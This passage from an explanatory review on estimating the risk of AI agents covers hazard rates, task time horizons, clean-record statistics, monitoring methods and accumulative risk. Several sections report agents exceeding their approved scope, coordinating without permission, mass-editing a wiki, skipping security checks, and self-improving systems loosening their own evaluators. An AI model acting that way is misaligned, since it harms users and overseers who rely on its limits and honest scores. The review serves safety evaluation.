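Bouke then checked whether 22 published incident reports and 102 published evaluations of agent safety, from January 2025 to September 2026, contain the information needed for the model. Most of the incidents happened during evaluations, internal tests or training, and only one in ordinary deployment. In 20 of the 22, the agent caused an effect outside its approved scope. The other two were experiments designed to keep the effect inside the test environment.

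Six incidents involved tasks that the agent could not complete within its approved scope, and nine reports were unclear about whether it could have. In 13 incidents the agent carried on when it could have stopped or asked for help, and five reports did not mention stopping either way. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command did not work because of a configuration error. A simple count of successful stops would give this agent a safe-stopping rate of zero, although it was clearly inclined to stop.

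The strongest numerical link between impossible tasks and out-of-scope behaviour comes from an OpenAI incident involving many agents. Of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks on which agents coordinated without permission. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to involve such coordination. This is not a ratio of hazard rates, because it does not account for the number of attempts, which OpenAI did not publish. Agents probably spend longer on tasks they cannot solve, so some of the difference may come from greater exposure.

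The evaluations had similar gaps.

| What the evaluators recorded | Evaluations, out of 102 |
|---|---|
| An out-of-scope effect or a violation of the task's specification | 87 |
| Safe stopping as an outcome in its own right | 26 |
| Both of these as outcomes in their own right | 20 |
| Blocked attempts separately from successful ones, at least in part | 23 |
| Running out of budget merged with failure | 79 |
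| No statement on whether the agent knew its budget | 90 |

The evaluators also defined an attempt in 17 different ways, from a single tool call to a minute of clock time. They released some or all of the step-by-step records for only 26 evaluations, none of which met every condition for estimating the full model. The experiment with 840 runs came closest, but it did not record safe stopping.

Bouke wrote both the model and the audit questions, so it is not surprising that few evaluations fit. A second, independent reader agreed with the first about safe stopping in 77% of the incident reports, but about whether the task was feasible in only 55%. Grouping runs that exhausted their budget with runs that failed is a problem for any survival analysis, though, because the analyst can no longer tell which runs were censored.

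By June 2026, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had collected 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Such a list shows what agents can do, but nobody can calculate a hazard rate from it without knowing how many runs took place and how many incidents went unreported.

### The task time horizon and the half-life

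Researchers have much better data on ordinary failure, meaning runs in which an agent does not complete its task. The best-known measure is the task time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Length here means how long the task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which is to estimate how long each task takes a human expert, run the agent about six times on each one, and fit an S-shaped curve that relates success to task length. The tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Agents are often several times faster than people, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in much less time.

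METR's original study found that the 50% horizon had been doubling about every seven months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in METR's November 2026 update, the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, and recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The human times are less reliable for long tasks. METR's January 2026 release used measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in them could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that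 rely on vision.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, treated the time a person would need for a task as exposure and proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate per minute of that time. The 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, is then its half-life. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

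Such a pattern may arise because a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and failing any of them means failing the whole task. An agent that often noticed and repaired its mistakes would do better than this. The model also predicts that the horizon shrinks as users demand more reliability, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which gives a predicted 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR had estimated 15 minutes, which was within the margin of error.

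Hamilton (2026) tested the idea with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change during a task:

probability of success = e^(−(t/L)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, L sets the scale, and k sets the shape. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for people. Taken literally, these values mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has survived the early part of a task, and that this effect is stronger for people.

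Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and dropped the constant hazard rate. The change makes a large difference to anyone who needs a reliable agent. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, a constant hazard rate gives a 99% horizon of about 1 minute 44 seconds, while a declining rate with k = 0.6 gives about 6 seconds.

Neither figure is trustworthy, because METR's curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull. Each curve fit better for seven models in Hamilton's comparison. Yet according to Ord, the 99% horizon from METR's curve is about 20 times as long as the one from the Weibull. Hamilton estimates that it could take more than 10,000 tasks to tell the curves apart at very high reliability.

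### Why a constant hazard can look like a falling one

The apparent decline may come entirely from differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length, rather than from how agents behave during a task. Statisticians call such unobserved differences frailty. Suppose an agent starts 2,000 tasks. Half are hard, with a constant 50% chance of failure in each hour, and half are easy, with a constant 10% chance.

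| Hour | Hard tasks still going | Easy tasks still going | Failures during the hour | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 30% |
| 2 | 500 | 900 | 340 | 24% |
| 3 | 250 | 810 | 206 | 19% |
| 4 | 125 | 729 | 135 | 16% |
| 5 | 63 | 656 | 97 | 13% |

The overall failure rate falls by more than half in five hours, although the agent never becomes more reliable on any task. The rate falls because the hard tasks fail early, so the tasks still running are mostly easy ones.

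METR's data consist of separate tasks of different lengths, but the same thing happens there. If tasks of every length are half hard and half easy, the agent completes 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. A constant hazard rate that matched the 70% would give 49% for two-hour tasks and 34% for three-hour tasks. An analyst who fitted a Weibull curve would find a k below 1 and might conclude that the agent recovers from its mistakes.

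Real tasks seem to vary this much. METR reports that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Ord raised the problem in a 2025 footnote but did not return to it when he accepted that hazard rates decline.

### What repeated runs can show

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that, under standard assumptions about frailty, every within-task shape k at least as large as β, the slope of METR's curve, can produce exactly the same curve. If β is 0.8, for instance, the hazard rate within each task could be falling slightly (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or rising steeply (k = 2). Testing more tasks would not show which is true, because all three cases predict the same success rate at every task length.

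Running each task more than once can help. In the example with hard and easy tasks, suppose the agent tries every one-hour task twice. Both runs succeed on 25% of the hard tasks and 81% of the easy ones, or 53% overall, which equals the agent's success rate on a single run of a two-hour task. This match is expected if the hazard rate is constant, because two separate one-hour runs then carry the same total hazard as one two-hour run.

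If the hazard rate rose during a task, one two-hour run would be more dangerous than two one-hour runs, and a single run with the same risk as the two one-hour runs would be shorter than two hours. If the rate fell, that single run would be longer than two hours. In general, the probability that two runs of length t both succeed equals the probability that one run of length 2^(1/k) × t succeeds, so an evaluator who knows how both probabilities vary with run length can calculate k.

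This requires several assumptions. Runs of the same task must be independent given the task's difficulty, and the mix of difficulties must be the same at every length. Interpreting k as a change in the hazard rate during a task also requires what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first part of a long task is as hard as a whole task of that part's length. If long tasks are harder from the first minute, an agent's success rate will fall steeply with length even if its hazard rate stays constant during each task.

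Zhao applied the method to two sets of METR data, one with 41,629 runs of 170 tasks and the other with 24,008 runs of 228 tasks. The main analyses gave no evidence of a declining hazard rate, and for many of the leading models they suggested a rising one. In the newer data, nine of the ten leading models had a k significantly above 1. But none did when Zhao used only tasks whose human times METR had measured, so this result is fragile. Zhao also cites an anonymous paper that independently corrected the Weibull fits for frailty and found values of k above 1.

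The prefix assumption remains the main obstacle. Data that record only whether the agent finished are usually not enough to test it, because a single survival curve can fit nearly any set of success rates that fall with task length. Testing the assumption requires checking the agent's work partway through.

### The same first steps inside a longer task

Zhao did this in four experiments with a simple arithmetic task. The model receives a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At each step it multiplies the current number by an entry from one list and adds an entry from the other. The first 24 steps of a 48-step problem are the same as in its 24-step version, so any difference in accuracy on those steps comes from the task's length.

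Each experiment used 100 new problems, and the model tried each problem eight times at each length. The replication ran at two temperature settings. The table shows the drop in the share of runs that got all the shared steps right.

| Experiment | Model | Steps compared | Drop in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | First 24, in tasks of 24 and 48 | 15.5 | 10.7 to 20.1 |
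| Replication, temperature 1 | Qwen3-8B | The same | 14.0 | 9.8 to 18.4 |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | The same | 12.8 | 8.3 to 17.6 |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | The same | 9.5 | 5.1 to 14.1 |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | First 48, in tasks of 48 and 96 | 31.5 | 26.0 to 36.7 |

In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs of the short task got the first 24 steps right, compared with 573 of 800 runs of the long task. In the replication with recommended settings, the long task's extra errors came mainly near the end of the shared steps. The failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

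The longer lists in the prompt seem to be the main cause. For Qwen3-8B, they lowered accuracy by 11.5 points while adding only 144 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads). Asking for more steps made little difference once the lists were equally long. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists lowered accuracy by about 17 points, and asking for more steps lowered it by another 11. That second effect fell to about 8 points when Zhao excluded runs that gave no readable answer.

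The prefix assumption therefore failed for both models, but the hazard rate could still have changed during a run. Zhao tested this by comparing the two halves of the long runs, which does not require the assumption. If the average hazard rate does not rise during a run, the chance of getting all 48 steps right on a given problem is at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot, the average result was about 50 percentage points below this minimum, so the hazard rate rose on at least some problems. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, with the correct starting number, the error rate fell back to the level of a short task.

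These are small experiments on two open models, and adding up numbers from a list is very different from an agent's work. Zhao fixed the main tests in advance but did not register the plans externally. Still, the results consistently point in the same direction, which makes it hard to assume that the prefix assumption holds in METR's tasks, where nobody has tested it. So far, there is only limited evidence that agents become less reliable as a task goes on, and no good evidence that they become more reliable.

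### From failed tasks to harmful acts

Most of this evidence concerns mistakes, which are not necessarily dangerous. An agent may fail harmlessly by giving up, or it may complete its task by doing something forbidden. METR's curve combines all unsuccessful runs, so an analyst cannot recover the hazard rate for out-of-scope effects from it. A longer task time horizon could lower the danger per task if the agent finishes sooner and has less reason to look for a forbidden shortcut. It could also raise the total danger if users then give the agent longer tasks and larger budgets.

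There is some reason to expect the hazard rate for harmful acts to rise during long tasks, because an agent has to keep following its restrictions just as it has to keep carrying out the steps of its task. *The Missing Boundary*, an experiment by Ying and colleagues that Bouke describes, is a more direct example. Agents that work for a long time often condense their earlier instructions and results to save space. When the condensed version left out the limits on what the agents were authorised to do, they lost control in 87% of runs. In another part of the experiment, restoring the original limits reduced the rate from 62% to zero, although the agents still had the same tools.

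Frailty can also distort estimates of danger by making the hazard rate appear to rise. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are feasible and half are impossible. On a feasible task, the agent has a 50% chance of finishing at each attempt and never causes an out-of-scope effect. On an impossible task, it never stops and has a 2% chance of causing one at each attempt. Averaged over the runs still going, the hazard rate starts at 1% and climbs towards 2%, because the feasible tasks finish and impossible ones make up a growing share of those left.

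An evaluator who ignored this could badly misjudge the safe budget. The probability of an out-of-scope effect passes 5% at the sixth attempt and eventually approaches 50%. But the average chances at the first attempt are 25% for completion and 1% for an out-of-scope effect. Bouke's formula converts these to a long-run probability of only 3.8%, so a 5% tolerance would seem to allow any number of attempts. The evaluator can avoid the error by estimating the hazard rates separately for feasible and impossible tasks, or by running each task several times to see how much the tasks differ.

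An experiment that measured danger properly would combine both approaches. The evaluator would run the same tasks repeatedly at several lengths, check the agent's behaviour at fixed points, and record every blocked attempt and every safe stop. Bouke also proposes varying the budget and telling only some of the agents what it is. For the tested version of the agent, this would produce a usable hazard rate for events that occur in perhaps one run in a hundred. That rate may not apply to the next version, and much rarer events may not occur in the runs at all.

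## What does a record without catastrophe prove about a system that keeps changing?

For the rarest harms, the only evidence may be a record of nothing going wrong. How much that record proves depends on its length and on whether the same system is still in use.

### A clean record for a fixed system

Suppose an AI system has run unchanged for 1,000 days without a catastrophe. If its hazard rate is h per day, the chance of such a record is e^(−1000h). A hazard rate of 0.003 per day would produce a clean record only 5% of the time, so 0.003 is the 95% upper confidence limit on the hazard rate. In general, this limit is about 3 divided by the number of clean days.

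At 0.003 a day, the cumulative hazard over the next year is about 1.1 and the probability of a catastrophe is about 67%. The record shows only that the risk could be this high. The system would have to run for about 300 years without a catastrophe before the same method gave an upper limit of 1% on the yearly probability.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, preferred a single prediction to an upper limit. For an assessor who starts with no opinion about the hazard rate, and then sees a clean record of length t₀, they derived

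probability of surviving a further time t = t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean days, this gives a 27% chance of failure in the next year. The chance that the system will last as long again without failing is 50%, however long the record is.

Both calculations assume that somebody would have recorded a catastrophe. Human extinction would leave nobody to record it, so any record that people can read will show that it hasn't happened. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on humanity's survival so far.

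### Why testing can't demonstrate extreme reliability

Civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By their formula, an assessor with no prior opinion would need to see a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving a system even odds of surviving another billion.

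An assessor who starts with a more favourable opinion of a system can require less testing, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that opinion. In one example, the system must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the testers have time for only a thousand hours of testing. To conclude that the system meets the requirement, they essentially have to believe that it does before they start testing.

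Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait about 1.1 million years on average to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

AI developers can test far more copies of a system than aircraft makers can. With a million copies, the expected wait falls to about 14 months. But a million agents that each run for a day provide no evidence about dangers that take months to build up, such as those from a growing memory. The test tasks must also resemble those the system will face in use. If the copies are working in the real world, the test exposes people to the catastrophe whose probability it is meant to measure.

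Redundancy does not solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli describe three separately written programs that vote on an answer once a second. Each program has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong on each vote. If their errors are independent, the chance that a majority is wrong at some point in an hour is about 1 in 100 million. If the errors may be related, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Showing that the programs rarely fail together would take as much testing as showing that one program rarely fails.

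Littlewood and Strigini argue that a developer could achieve extreme reliability in software, but that no one could know it until the software had been in use for a very long time. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the engineering standard IEC 61508-7 also acknowledges that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate such reliability. One practical response is to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines, for example, told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection.

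### When failures become rarer

Less severe failures do happen during testing, and developers fix their causes. Engineers describe this with recurrent-event models, which cover repeated failures of one system. If N(t) is the expected number of failures by day t, the current failure rate is the slope of N(t) today. In a reliability-growth model, the curve flattens over time because repairs make failures rarer.

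Suppose N(t) = 2√t, so that the slope is 1/√t.

| Day | Failures so far | Average rate so far | Present rate | Failures expected in the next 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.2 a day | 0.1 a day | 8.3 |
| 400 | 40 | 0.1 a day | 0.05 a day | 4.7 |
| 1,600 | 80 | 0.05 a day | 0.025 a day | 2.5 |

On day 400 the average is 0.1 failures a day, but the present rate is half that. Someone who used the average would expect ten failures over the next 100 days, about double the correct expectation. In practice, an analyst has to estimate the curve from the dates of the failures. With 40 failures, the 95% interval for the present rate runs from about 0.03 to 0.08 a day.

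The table also shows diminishing returns. To halve the rate again after day 400, the developer needs another 1,200 days and 40 more failures. Littlewood and Strigini found a similar pattern in a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so testers fix them first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing one improves the system less. In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

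Growth models therefore don't help an assessor who needs to show extreme reliability. Butler and Finelli took a program whose chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to under 0.08% over six versions, and assumed that it would keep improving at this rate. To reach one failure in a billion hours, even if the program received only one input a minute, the programmers would have to remove about 17 bugs. Finding the last one would take about 22 billion test cases, or 42 years of testing at a thousand times normal speed.

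### What an update does to the evidence

A growth curve is useful only if the repairs work. According to Littlewood and Strigini, most growth models assume that every fix works, or average out the occasional setback. But a bad fix can add any amount of danger, and they saw no way to become confident in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards. They also cite evidence that some large programs reach a stage where the next fix is as likely to make the program worse as better.

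Replacing the model inside an AI system is a much larger change than fixing a bug. Suppose the developer of the system with N(t) = 2√t replaces its model on day 400. The developer should expect 1.5 failures in the next 30 days if the old curve still applies, but 11 if the new model starts at the beginning of a similar curve. The developer can't tell from the 40 earlier failures which forecast is right.

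The same problem affects a record without failures. Suppose a system runs for 1,000 days without a failure, then receives an update and runs for another 30 days without one. The assessor can discard the evidence from before the update, give it less weight, or argue that it still applies in full. The last two columns use Littlewood and Strigini's formula.

| Treatment of the old record | Clean days that count | 95% upper limit per day | Chance of failure in the next 30 days | Chance of failure in the next year |
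|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard it | 30 | 0.10 | 50% | 92% |
| Count each old day as a tenth of a day | 130 | 0.023 | 19% | 74% |
| Transfer it in full | 1,030 | 0.0029 | 2.8% | 26% |

Discarding the old record whenever the system changes avoids false reassurance, but it means treating the system as new even after someone corrects a spelling mistake. A developer who releases an update every month would never have more than a month of evidence.

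Discounting the old record seems a reasonable compromise, and the power prior is a formal statistical method for doing it. The weight is hard to choose because the old record doesn't determine whether an old day should count as a tenth of a new one or a half. An assessor with records of many previous updates could estimate the weight from how much the failure rate usually changed.

A single weight can also misrepresent the danger, because many updates probably leave the risk about the same while a few make it much worse. Suppose a system has a hazard rate of 0.0001 a day, a bad update would raise it to 0.01, and the developer's 18 previous updates were all harmless. For a method that has succeeded n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 95% here. The chance of a catastrophe in the 30 days after the next update is then 1.6%,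 compared with 0.3% without the update. About four fifths of that 1.6% comes from the 5% chance that the update is bad.

If those 30 days pass without a catastrophe, the probability that the update was bad falls only from 5% to 3.8%. After 300 days without one, it would be about 0.3%, but by then the developer may well have released another version.

An old system's record is evidence about a new system only if there is reason to think the two are similar in the ways that matter. Littlewood and Strigini accept arguments from similarity for small changes to designs whose parts interact in simple, well-understood ways, but they add that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. The argument is strongest when an update only removes something, such as an agent's permission to make payments. It is weak for a retrained model, because retraining can alter behaviour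 the developer never meant to change.

### Evidence that expires

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. In their view, the evidence has no set expiry date but is valid only while those conditions stay materially the same. Whenever a developer changes a prompt, policy, model, tool, skill or workflow, somebody should record the change and retest the affected parts.

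Identifying the affected parts may be the hardest step. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, a technician accepts it, and the wrong action follows, although no component appears to have failed on its own. Retesting only the document collection after it changed might not have revealed the problem.

One proposal is to keep a single failure record across updates, with the version, documents, tools and memory policy as explanatory variables. Each update then counts as a repair, and the analyst compares how fast the failure count N(t) grows before and after it. This makes good use of old data when failures are common, but the comparison is slow when they are rarer. If an update doubles the rate from 0.05 to 0.1 a day, the expected number of failures over the next 100 days rises from five to ten. A rule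 that flags ten or more failures in that period would miss the doubling 46% of the time. The record would normally contain no catastrophes to compare, either before or after an update.

### Counts without exposure

An analyst also needs to know how much opportunity the system had to fail. Pan and colleagues accounted for this in their study of self-driving cars tested on California's public roads from December 2017 to November 2019. They divided the number of disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode, by the miles driven.

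| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in the rate per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% (could be chance) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% (could be chance) |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because it drove by far the most miles. Pan and colleagues could not distinguish its apparent improvement from no change after correcting for the variation in its monthly counts, which was about twice what the usual assumption of independent events allows. Without that correction, the improvement looked weakly significant. Disengagements are also an imperfect measure of danger, since they miss dangerous driving in which nobody takes over.

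Published reports of incidents involving AI agents don't come with a comparable figure for how much the agents were used. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) covers six reports from September, the first under a new disclosure framework, and Forlini reported four more in October. Without knowing how many tasks the agents performed, we can't conclude from the drop that they became safer, or calculate a failure rate from the ten reports. Ten incidents would be a rate of one in 100,000 over a million tasks, but one in 100 million over a billion.

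The counts also depend on what OpenAI chooses to look for and publish. The September cases arose during training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, so they are not a sample of ordinary use. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes agents that took over a German-language coding wiki and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the case because it resembled others the company had already shared. A failure rate has to include repeated failures, though leaving them out may be sensible when choosing instructive examples. An analyst would also have to decide whether to count the wiki incident as one failure or count each edit separately.

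METR's collection of incidents has the same limitation. It includes 13 incidents from the published safety documentation for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, seven for Opus 4.7 and one for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview may be more prone to misbehave, but Anthropic may also have run it on more tasks, watched it more closely or described its behaviour in more detail. METR included only incidents described in enough detail, so a developer that reports incidents more openly will tend to look worse.

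Pan and colleagues conclude that such reports are useful for classifying causes but not for estimating rates. They call for a shared database that records each failure with the system's version, tools, permissions and exposure, measured for example in hours of work or tool calls. No such database exists for AI agents.

### Systems that improve themselves

Keeping track of versions becomes harder when an AI system writes its own updates. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, propose to evaluate such a system at four levels:

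- A state is one version of the system, including its model, memory, skills and tools. Testing it shows how safe that version is.
- An accepted update is a change from one state to the next. Testing before and after shows what the change did.
- A trajectory is the whole series of states, in which small or delayed effects can add up.
- A lineage includes everything that inherits from a version, such as skills copied by other agents or models trained on its output.

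Comparing each update only with the version before it can miss a decline that adds up over many updates. Suppose an agent breaks its safety rules in 2% of tests, and its developer accepts any update that raises this figure by no more than one percentage point. After 20 updates, each of which passes, the agent could be breaking its rules in 22% of tests. The developer can prevent this by also comparing every version with the original on the same tests.

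Those tests have to stay outside the system's control. If the agent can revise its own evaluator, its score may rise only because the evaluator has become more lenient. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Song and colleagues in which the scores used to accept updates rose while correctness, measured from outside, fell. To judge a change to the improvement procedure itself, the paper proposes paired continuations, in which the developer would let the system continue from the same version with the old procedure and with the new one, on equal budgets.

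Roesner and Kohno (2026) ran an experiment on inherited danger using Hyperagents, a system in which a "meta-agent" rewrites both a working agent and its own method of improvement. They gave it programming tasks involving websites with self-signed security certificates, which normally fail the check that confirms a site's identity. The meta-agent responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks they hadn't seen before, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

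This experiment shows that a dangerous change can survive later updates, but Pu and colleagues don't give a failure rate, so we can't tell how often this happens. Gong and colleagues add that similar failures in several descendants don't prove inheritance, because each may have learned the same shortcut separately. Researchers therefore need a record of where each change came from. Deleting the original source may not remove copies in its descendants.

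### Watching for a change

Even if an old record can't guarantee that a new version is safe, the operator can keep monitoring the new version. But an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only for a single look at the data. An operator who repeats the test every day as the data build up will eventually get a false alarm.

Some sequential tests stay valid no matter when the operator stops. Suppose a failure rate of 0.05 a day is acceptable and 0.1 is not. The operator keeps a score that starts at 1, shrinks by about 5% a day and doubles with each failure. This score equals the probability of the observed record at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate. If the true rate is 0.05, the average score stays at 1, and by Ville's inequality the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The operator can therefore check the score as often as they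 like and raise the alarm at 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

A stricter alarm takes longer to go off. The table shows the average delay if the higher rate applies from the start.

| True failure rate | Alarm at 20 (false alarms at most 5%) | Alarm at 100 (false alarms at most 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 a day | 155–191 days | 238–274 days |
| 0.5 a day | 10–12 days | 16–18 days |

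The test detects a tenfold increase within two weeks but needs about half a year to detect a doubling. It takes longer if the system deteriorates after a long good period. After 400 days at the acceptable rate, the score has typically fallen to about 0.002, and if the failure rate then doubles, the score needs about 320 extra days to return to 1. The operator can avoid this delay by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The alarm then comes sooner, but the 5% guarantee no longer holds, and false alarms will occur from time to time.

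If usage is growing, the operator should also count failures per task, not per day. Otherwise, a rise in the number of tasks could set off the alarm even though the system is no more likely to fail on any given task.

Sequential tests that count only catastrophes can't give much warning. If the acceptable rate is one catastrophe in 1,000 days and the feared rate is one in 100, each catastrophe multiplies the score by ten, so the score can't reach the alarm threshold of 20 before the second catastrophe. Monitors have to watch for more common events instead, such as blocked attempts to exceed permissions, and someone has to show that these become more frequent when the danger of a catastrophe rises.

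Even the more common events may be hard to count, because a person often has to judge whether an output was harmful. Banerjee and Raju describe a method by Zhang and colleagues that detects harmful shifts by combining many automated judgements with a small number of reliable ones, with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. An operator can use methods like this to learn that risk has passed a threshold, but not to identify which part of the system is responsible.

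### What CENTRY proves

CENTRY, Banerjee and Raju's method for continual risk estimation, is also meant to identify the cause. It predicts how the monitored system will behave and measures how surprising the actual behaviour is. It then infers hidden risk levels for the data, hardware and model, chooses an intervention, and updates its own predictions.

Banerjee and Raju's example is an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. When asked about combining two drugs, it confidently replies, without a source, that no special review is needed. CENTRY had given such a reply a 4% probability. After the reply, CENTRY estimates a 97.7% probability of elevated risk from the data and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer. It then predicts that the probability of elevated risk will drop to about 2%. Banerjee and Raju chose all of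 these numbers for illustration, including the effect of the intervention, so the example shows how the calculation works but not whether it would protect anyone.

The mathematical results include a limit on how long CENTRY takes to detect a lasting rise in risk:

average delay ≤ Δ / [(1 − a)γ − 0.8σ]

Here Δ is the distance between the risk estimate when the change begins and the level where it will settle, and γ is the distance between the alarm threshold and that final level. The persistence, a, is the share of a deviation that remains after one monitoring cycle, and σ is the size of the random movements in the estimate. Suppose the estimate starts at −1 and will settle at +1, with a = 0.9 and σ = 0.1. With a threshold of 0, the average delay is at most 99 cycles, and false alarms occur in at most 0.004% of cycles when nothing is wrong. Lowering the threshold to −0.5 reduces the upper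 bound on the average delay to 28 cycles but raises the upper bound on false alarms to 4.7% of cycles.

The delay result has a serious weakness as a guarantee of detection because it assumes that the monitor knows how the risk level behaves after a change, and uses that knowledge correctly, from the moment the change happens. A real monitor would have to discover the change first. The result also requires random disturbances that follow a bell curve and a risk level that responds linearly. In the example, if σ were 0.13 and the threshold 0, the denominator would be negative and the result would put no limit on the delay.

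Another result is that total risk falls on average if interventions succeed often enough. Suppose the risk from each of CENTRY's three components can grow by up to one unit when an intervention fails, while a successful intervention removes at least two units in total. The result then guarantees a fall only if interventions succeed more than 60% of the time. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that this success rate depends on the deployment and that good predictions alone can't establish it.

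A further problem for CENTRY is that behaviour can be dangerous without being surprising. Banerjee and Raju recognise this, so CENTRY calculates the risk levels in every cycle, whether or not anything surprising happened. But a monitor that keeps learning from the system it watches may come to treat a slow decline as normal, and their results don't rule this out for a real AI system.

The researchers have not yet tested CENTRY experimentally on large AI systems or standard benchmarks. Among other evaluations, they propose degrading one component at a time, for example by corrupting the data or substituting a less robust model, and checking whether the right risk level rises while the others stay the same. This would also measure the actual detection delay and false-alarm rate, at least for faults they thought to introduce.

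## How can harm be measured when no single event marks it?

Failure records and sequential tests count events, such as a data leak or a blocked attempt to exceed permissions. Some of the harm people fear from AI may happen without any such event. For example, people could slowly lose the ability to check AI systems' answers, and no log would record when that happened.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

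*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways AI could cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. The decisive route is a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. More broadly, accumulative risk is the risk of serious harm that builds up from many small effects, with no single decisive event.

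Kasirzadeh illustrates the second route with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and household devices are easy to hack. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents, markets crash, and riots and wars follow. A society without the earlier damage might have recovered from the same blackout.

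A hazard rate is still useful in this scenario, because the final collapse is an event. Suppose a shock of that size arrives once in 20 years on average. If society would survive 99 out of 100 such shocks, the hazard rate for collapse is 0.05% a year. If resilience falls until society would survive only four out of five, the rate rises to 1% a year, even though shocks are no more frequent. An assessor therefore has to measure how far resilience has declined to know the hazard rate.

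The leading argument for accumulative risk does not depend on a final shock. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human work. The paper reports that labour has received about 60% of US economic output for over a century. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that keep people in charge will tend to lose out to those that don't.

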